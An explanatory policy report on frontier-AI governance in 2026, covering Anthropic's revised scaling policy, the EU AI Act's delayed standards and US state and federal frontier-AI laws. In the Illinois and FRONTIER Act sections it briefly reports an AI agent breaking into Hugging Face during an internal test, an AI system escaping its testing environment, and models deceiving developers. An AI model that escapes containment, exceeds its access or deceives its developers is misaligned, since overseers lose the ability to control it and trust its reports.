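In November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part was the automated-research threshold, Anthropic's promises to delay could soon apply.

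OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier included provisions about competitors in their frameworks. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. This last condition would still let OpenAI's safeguards fall to just above those of the least careful developer.

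Google DeepMind's condition is broader. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company recommends some measures for the whole industry, because they protect society only if all relevant developers take them. It adds that its own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. So by early 2026, none of the three companies was promising to keep its strictest safeguards regardless of what its rivals did.

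### The argument for the change

Anthropic's main premise is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

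For that to happen, leakage would have to exceed 1, for instance because customers, researchers and investors moved to a much more careless rival. But the rival would need enough chips and staff to take over the leader's work, and a pause would stop the leader's advances, which the rival might have been learning from. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation had "not yet arisen", so the premise is a forecast, and the company gave no estimate of how much activity would move.

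Anthropic also argues that it cannot build some safeguards alone. It cites a report by the research institute RAND on protecting models from theft, which describes five levels of security. RAND called the highest level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. This is a better reason to ask governments for help than to build the models before that help arrives.

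A third premise was Anthropic's hope that when a model crossed a threshold, other companies and governments would see the danger and act together. But it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available before the trials finish. Meanwhile, the political climate in Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

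Finally, Anthropic thinks hard promises distort planning. Under the old policy, it could have avoided a pause by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy, but it says this would have defeated the purpose. The three-month testing interval had already caused a smaller version of the problem by pushing staff to run tests often when they could have been making them more thorough.

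The testing example is an argument against fixing details years ahead. It is a weaker argument against promising to wait until safeguards are adequate, a promise Anthropic retained in 2024 when it loosened the details. The case for dropping that promise rests on the argument about careless rivals, which depends on the untested forecast of what rivals would do.

### Is a promise that can change worth anything?

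Critics say that Anthropic gave up the promise just when keeping it might have begun to require sacrifices. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists version 3 among actions he thinks contradict the company's claims about safety, because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

Some earlier changes fit this complaint. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. The company said that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This may be correct, but Anthropic was deciding whether to relax a rule that was about to apply to it. Some amendments have instead strengthened oversight of the company. In April 2026, for example, it gave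 the trust power to approve or reject its choice of outside reviewers.

Amodei answered Calvin by listing choices that he said had cost Anthropic something, including strict filters on biological questions and the delayed release of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial. These choices are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, but a rival cannot tell from them what Anthropic will do next time.

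The change may have given rivals less reason to be careful, depending on the game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional promise by Anthropic would never have given them a reason to match it. In an assurance game, the change does more harm, because developers need to know that others' promises will hold under pressure, and Anthropic has shown that its board can revise this one.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had long promoted if-then commitments, defends looser commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One of his aims was to influence governments, which he argues "doesn't rely on commitments being ironclad". Legislators could treat companies' existing practices as a minimum if the political will to reduce AI risk was strong, and voluntary practices might be the best anyone could get if it was weak.

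Readers had understood the earlier promises differently. In a LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter quoted an earlier article that described if-then commitments as including a delay "if needed". The commenter thought it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". The other side pointed out that the article dealt mainly with government policy and discussed escape clauses. The article had also warned that responsible developers might keep such commitments while others did not. Both readings have some support, which suggests the promise was less clear than many people thought.

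Karnofsky's reply is convincing for the parts of the policy that legislators can copy. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The reply is less convincing as an answer to Calvin, who asked what would make a company stop when no law requires it to.

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic has replaced its old promise. At the automated-research threshold, it now commits to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap and accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. The penalty is therefore to its reputation, which may matter a good deal to a company that recruits and sells partly on its record of caution, but much less to a competitor that makes no such claims.

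### What other developers copied

Other developers have copied the cheaper and more visible parts of Anthropic's policy. At least eleven had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, and anyone can check whether a company has done so. Anthropic has shown that classifiers against biological weapons are affordable, and it says that some companies have adopted similar ones.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another way practices spread. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls the general effect a "Race to the Top". As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has a strong interest in believing this account, but it is a plausible way for a small measure to spread without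 an agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that a company trying to lead also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. He thinks this harm outweighs the benefit if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

The promise to pause has spread only as a written commitment. The Seoul signatories accepted it for extreme cases, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind then made parts of their safeguards depend on what competitors do, and Anthropic later did the same. Pausing sets a company back far more than adding a classifier does, and a company is most tempted to keep going when its rivals have already paused.

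Anthropic has still slowed down by choice. In November 2026 it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. He called the company's recent delays "costly", Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports, and in the same essay described stopping AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable". A rival could reasonably expect Anthropic to accept a delay of weeks, but has little basis for predicting a longer one.

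## The EU AI Act and its late technical standards

The EU passed the AI Act in 2024 but left much of the technical detail to standards that outside experts would write. In 2026 it postponed some of the Act's most important duties, largely because those standards came late.

### What the standards are for

The Act places heavy duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. Others are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. The Act states these duties in general terms and does not specify, for example, how to test for bias or exactly what to log.

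Harmonised standards are supposed to supply it. These are European technical standards, and once the European Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Firms may comply in other ways, but then they must show that their own method is good enough.

If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows a cited standard on bias, a regulator must start by assuming that the company has met the duties the standard covers. Without such a standard, the company must choose its own tests and hope that the regulator accepts them.

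### From request to citation

Two private organisations write these standards, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. A standard goes through five steps.

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request that lists the subjects to cover.
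2. Experts, most of whom take part through their national standards bodies, write a draft in one of JTC 21's working groups.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment, and the national bodies vote.
4. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a final vote.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

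Standards bodies work by consensus, which usually means that no one sustains an objection on an important point. This is a weaker requirement than a rule that lets any participant block a proposal, but reaching consensus still takes time because the working group has to answer each objection.

Trade unions and consumer groups can take part but cannot vote. A union presentation at an event held by CEN-CENELEC (2026) described their right to give an opinion as having "limited teeth". To influence the vote, they would have to persuade the 34 national bodies one by one, and they do not have an expert to send to each. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

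### Why the standards were late

The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, which they also missed.

The first deadline was probably unrealistic. The EU did not publish the Act's final text until July 2024, fourteen months after the request for standards, which left nine months to finish them.

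The volume of comments also slowed the work. By December 2025 the group writing the risk management standard was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Commission had found that the cybersecurity draft did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard, so the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. The group working on datasets was asking for more contributions.

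Commission officials told JTC 21 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The newsletter's details support this explanation better than the idea that a reluctant country held everyone up. The quality management group's members agreed unanimously when they finished their draft in October 2025. JTC 21 seems to have had too few people for the number of documents and objections it had to handle.

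#### The measures of 2025

On 30 September, the boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, ETUC reported. In mid-October they asked JTC 21 to have small groups of experienced experts finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the final vote if the vote at public enquiry was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measures as exceptional and temporary, and gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for making the standards available.

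If the final vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry can't be addressed until the next edition of the standard. A national body that likes most of a draft but wants one serious fault corrected must either vote against the whole text or accept the fault until then. Some JTC 21 experts objected to the measures, and the committee's chair drew up a plan to take their concerns into account.

#### What was ready by late 2026

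EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the procedure. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and had published it by the end of July, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called it harmonised. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. That month, the Parliament's researchers reported that all the other standards were still in development. The table lists the main ones, using the titles in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

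| Subject | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, sent to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, sent to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
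| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The one finished standard helps the company with the hiring software only a little. It sets out how the company can organise and document its work to meet Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The company still has no cited standard for testing the software for bias or for designing it so that a recruiter can overrule it.

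EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about 50 weeks after its public enquiry began. At that pace, the logging standard would appear there in May 2027. The catalogue page iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* projects publication at the end of that month, with citation later. The logging draft entered its enquiry more than fifteen months after its due date. At the same pace, any draft that had not entered public enquiry by 18 December 2026 would not be ready when the first high-risk duties now begin.

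### How the delay changed the law

The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The Parliament approved the AI amendments on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, approved them on 29 June. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, six days before the duties were due to apply.

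| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Parts of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The postponement covered a large part of the Act, but the Omnibus left other parts in force, including the bans on certain practices and the duties for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers make. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

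#### The case for waiting

In the recitals to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Parliament and the Council argued that keeping the old date would have raised the cost of compliance without good reason. Firms would have had to work out for themselves what the Act required, and authorities in different countries might have given them different answers. Several member states had also not yet set up the authorities to supervise the rules. A firm that designed its own tests in 2026 might have had to replace them a year later, when the standard came out, and small firms would have found this hardest to afford.

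Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the EU was not backing down from its rules and only wanted the standards and guidelines to be ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The article also mentions lobbying by large American and European technology companies and objections from Washington, so the missing standards may not have been the only reason for the delay.

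#### The case against

If the Act's duties don't apply until the technical standards are ready, companies that don't want those duties benefit from delay. Companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, and some of those companies would rather not have the duties. When a committee is short of experts, a company can slow it down by not sending any. During the delay, a job applicant rejected by a faulty system has less protection than the Act promised.

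Firms also did not strictly need the standards to comply. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian member of JTC 21 welcomes the extra time but advises companies to keep preparing. The writer notes that the requirements have not changed and that firms can show they have taken risks, rights and human oversight seriously, as the Act requires, without a certificate. This weakens the claim that compliance was impossible without the extra time.

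The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Parliament and the Council listed these among the items that were late, so the Commission shares responsibility for the delay with JTC 21.

#### Fixed dates

The Commission first wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. That would have given opponents of the duties a strong reason to delay the standards, at least until a final cut-off date. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Reset* describes. If the standards are late again, the duties will begin anyway, and companies will have to comply without a presumption of conformity. Companies that expect this have a reason to help finish the standards.

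That reason weakens if companies doubt that the EU will keep to the new dates. The EU has already moved the dates once because the standards were not ready, and a company might reasonably guess that it would do so again.

The postponement also has a lasting effect, because a firm that lawfully puts a system on the market before the duties begin may generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. If one firm starts selling hiring software to private employers in November 2027 and another starts in January 2028, the second must comply at once, while the first can go on selling its existing design. Under the original timetable, both would have had to comply from the start. Many firms will probably lose this exemption within a few years because software changes often, but the exemption also gives them a reason to put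 off improvements.

By the summer of 2026 there was a good case for some delay, because no standard had been cited and many national authorities had not been set up. Leaving the duties without a fallback for so long was harder to justify, because the Commission had known since April 2025 that the standards were behind schedule.

### What firms could do in the meantime

#### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

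Companies could adopt an AI standard without waiting for JTC 21. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, including how to assign responsibility, assess risks and check its own procedures. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation follows it. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

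An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show compliance with the AI Act. According to ETUC's December newsletter, the standard does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements, which is why JTC 21 wrote EN 18286. ISO/IEC 42001 also concerns the organisation more than its products, so a certified company could still sell a biased hiring system. Certification is still a useful unilateral measure, because much of the paperwork and staff training should carry over to EN 18286 and customers can ask for the certificate now.

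#### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models had a different option, the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it with companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. These developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, and as of October 2026 the Commission was relying on the code and had not requested harmonised standards for them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, whose developers are expected to write and follow a safety framework, as several already did.

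Most leading Western developers signed the code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

The code is thus a coalition standard, but unusually, companies that do not sign it are still bound by the law it interprets. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while Meta, which refused to sign, must do so by other means, as must xAI for transparency and copyright. This leaves much less room for free riding than a purely voluntary pledge does.

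The code is still weaker than a harmonised standard because it gives no presumption of conformity. The think tank Chatham House calls it highly contested, non-binding and therefore vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. That description of the code is fair, but a company that withdrew from it would still have to meet the binding duties in the AI Act.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models, and it said it would treat signatories still putting the code into practice as acting in good faith. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce developers' duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

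The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. The same law therefore strengthened supervision of the largest developers while postponing the high-risk duties. By December 2026 the Commission had held its new powers for only four months, too short a time to judge whether they had made developers more careful.

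### Has the Brussels effect reached AI?

The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules abroad. It happens partly because foreign legislators copy the rules, and partly because companies may find it cheaper to sell one product that meets EU rules everywhere than to make a separate version for Europe.

Suppose a company would spend *c* to apply an EU rule to all its sales, and the EU accounts for a share *s* of those sales. If the cost rises in proportion to sales, applying the rule only in the EU costs *sc*, plus the cost *F* of maintaining a separate version. Selling one compliant product everywhere is cheaper when *F* is greater than (1 − *s*)*c*. If *c* is €10 million and a fifth of sales are in the EU, the company will choose a single product only if a separate version would cost more than €8 million to maintain. If both options cost more than its EU profits, it may leave the EU market.

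By this reasoning, the effect should be stronger for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems. A developer that tests a model for its ability to help build weapons is testing the same model it sells in America, and training a second model for Europe would be very expensive. The company with the hiring software could probably turn on extra logging and human review just for its European customers at little cost.

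The code of practice offers some support for this. American companies agreed to follow European guidance on testing and security, and some of the resulting practices will apply to models they sell everywhere. But it is unclear how much the companies changed, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the code existed. They may have signed partly because it covered things they already did.

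The main duties under the high-risk rules have not begun, so the rules provide no evidence yet about companies' behaviour. The EU postponed these duties, which also delays any influence they might have on products sold abroad.

Foreign legislators have been less keen to follow the EU than the theory of the Brussels effect predicts. Chatham House writes that the effect "has yet to materialize in AI", and that many governments that might have copied the EU have avoided strict regulation or turned to regional bodies, the United States or China. It adds that the EU has few leading AI companies, so critics accuse it of regulating an industry in which it has little at stake. South Korea is a partial exception. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses of AI, much as the EU does for high-risk ones, but its fines are far smaller.

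Others have also influenced the EU. Chatham House attributes the EU's turn towards competitiveness partly to pressure from industry and fear of an American backlash. The retaliation over its aviation rule had given the EU reason to take that fear seriously. France and Germany had already lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for the most general models. European standards also draw on international ones. JTC 21 is taking its detailed standard on logging from an ISO/IEC project, and it proposed adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard.

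Technical standards could still spread European rules abroad, less visibly than legislation does. Observers from Japan and Canada attended JTC 21's meeting in November 2025, and companies that sell in several countries have good reason to want the same tests accepted in all of them. But the European standards would have to be finished before other countries settle on standards of their own.

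## US state laws on frontier AI and the search for a federal standard

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois had. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to discourage such state laws. The sponsors of the leading House bill at first meant it to replace all three, but one sponsor is now rewriting it so that stricter state rules would survive.

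### From SB 1047 to SB 315

California's legislature passed the first of these bills, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, report safety incidents within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and could give the public a false sense of security.

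Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide how much risk to accept.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought most of the text into line with California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The table draws on a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and a think tank's comparison, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

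| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety framework, report on each new model, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, report on each new model, ownership details filed with the state | All of these |
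| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

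Illinois legislators kept much of California's wording. In both states, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, which must cover the same ten topics. All three laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

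The later laws also brought back parts of SB 1047. New York adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois adopted the annual audit. None of the three states has adopted the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down or the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

Illinois does not license AI auditors. Two more California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, came up for decision in September 2026 and deal with who may check AI companies. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

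### How much the laws demand

In an engrossed version printed before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) leaves much to developers. It requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" matters such as risk thresholds, safeguards and protection against theft. The developer may rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This wording would not stop a company from dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

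A company violates the law if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. For a company that had already published a framework voluntarily, the law adds a penalty for breaking it.

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has "substantially complied" with these requirements. The auditor can see unredacted documents, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with sensitive parts removed. But the auditor mainly compares the developer's conduct with the developer's own rules, so vague rules may be easier to pass than demanding ones, which gives developers some reason to promise less.

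The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. In the Illinois text, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. This rule would probably not have required a report in July 2026, when an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal OpenAI test. The definition also covers models that deceive their developers, but only where the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it.

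The state fines are small relative to developers' revenue. A first fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, and a smaller share for a larger developer. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of annual revenue.

### Why one state's law can work as a national rule

The reasoning behind the Brussels effect also applies within the United States. Few developers would give up customers in California, New York and Illinois, where about a fifth of Americans live. Much of what the laws require also has effects outside those states. People in Texas can read a framework that a company publishes for California, and an Illinois audit covers the company that makes the models Texans use.

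A single compliance process for all three states should also cost less than three separate ones. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets California's 15-day deadline too. Suppose separate processes would cost $2 million a year per state, or $6 million in total. If the developer could follow the strictest rule on every point for $3 million, it would save half.

A single compliance process can satisfy several states' laws if the rules differ only in strictness, but not if one state requires something that another forbids. The three frontier laws do not seem to conflict in this way, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that together they form "a de facto national compliance standard". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at Skadden, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, instead describe an "emerging patchwork" to which Illinois has added. The first description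 fits the main duties better, but a developer must still deal with a different agency in each state, and the next state need not use the same template.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill based on the same template. It included the same 10²⁶ threshold, extra duties for developers earning at least $500 million, and California's 15-day reporting deadline, and it added a child protection plan for popular chatbots. The template therefore appealed to at least some Republicans, although the bill failed.

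### Why some companies changed sides

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes and, once legislators had made many of them, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it endorsed SB 53. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley in Congress, had named disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing as ideas that both the large developers and safety advocates supported.

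The bills had changed more than the companies had. SB 1047 could have stopped a model's release, whereas SB 53 mostly wrote into law what leading developers already did. A company that has already published a safety framework needs to do little more to comply, and the law requires its rivals to publish one too.

In the fixed-cost game with five developers, if three have already adopted a measure voluntarily, a law that binds all five raises those three developers' payoffs from 0.5 to 3.5 each, so they have good reason to support it. The payoffs of the two that stayed out drop from 4.5 to 3.5 each, so they have reason to oppose it. If nobody had adopted the measure, all five would gain from a law, like the hockey players who would wear helmets if the league made them compulsory.

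Companies that take part can also influence the text. In Illinois, later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, published by the local radio site Rewind 93.5. Legislators also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue. A company that expects regulation may help one template spread to avoid facing a different law in every state, so its support for a bill does not prove that it wanted regulation.

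The wider technology industry is less willing to accept state AI laws. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

### The executive order of December 2025

The laws are most vulnerable to pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress has wide power to pre-empt them, but a president acting alone has very little.

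President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and told other agencies to look for ways to override them. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. The administration argued that the country needed one set of rules to keep pace with China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said it would leave child-safety laws alone (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Governors of both parties objected, including Florida's Ron DeSantis, a Republican, who said that "an executive order can't block states".

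The order did not stop Illinois or New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month. It seems to have had more effect in Utah. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill. A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 and plans to bring the bill back.

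Colorado also weakened its 2024 AI Act, a broader law than the three on frontier models. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said this removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suits may not have been the only reason for the change.

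In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. So far the administration has tried to override state laws mainly through the order, a legislative outline the White House issued in March, and the commission's draft, none of which is a statute.

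Opponents can also challenge state laws under the Constitution. Courts may strike down a state law that excessively burdens trade between states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although most of the farmers it affected were in other states. The ruling makes this argument harder to win against a safety law that treats local and outside companies alike. The right to free speech may be a more serious problem for the states. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated this right by requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate objectionable content. A developer could similarly argue that a state forces it to speak by requiring it to publish its views on catastrophic risk.

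### The FRONTIER Act

Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a more modest draft. It would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating AI model development, but left them free to regulate how people use AI. In return, it would have created federal duties. The Future of Privacy Forum shows that these duties closely followed the state laws.

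Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft into several bills and introduced the one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers models above the same 10²⁶ threshold but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue, both measured over the previous 36 months. This table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Each group in it also has the duties of the groups listed above it.

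| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework, register, and have an annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed outside body for continuing assessment |

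Because the FRONTIER Act counts spending, it would cover some new companies that are too small for the main duties in the three states. For example, a developer that earns $200 million a year and has spent $3 billion on AI in three years would need a framework and an audit under the Act.

The assessment of the largest developers would go further than the Illinois audit. The outside body would judge whether a model's safeguards were good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

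The federal definition of a critical incident is also broader, because loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

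The comparison is less clear for ordinary violations. The bill allows fines of $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated it as a single violation. The Future of Privacy Forum thought a similar clause in the June draft might still be weaker than the state laws, which do not clearly cap fines for a continuing violation at $1 million a day.

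In exchange for these duties, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. The office's summary mentions no three-year limit like the one in the June draft.

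### One rulebook or many

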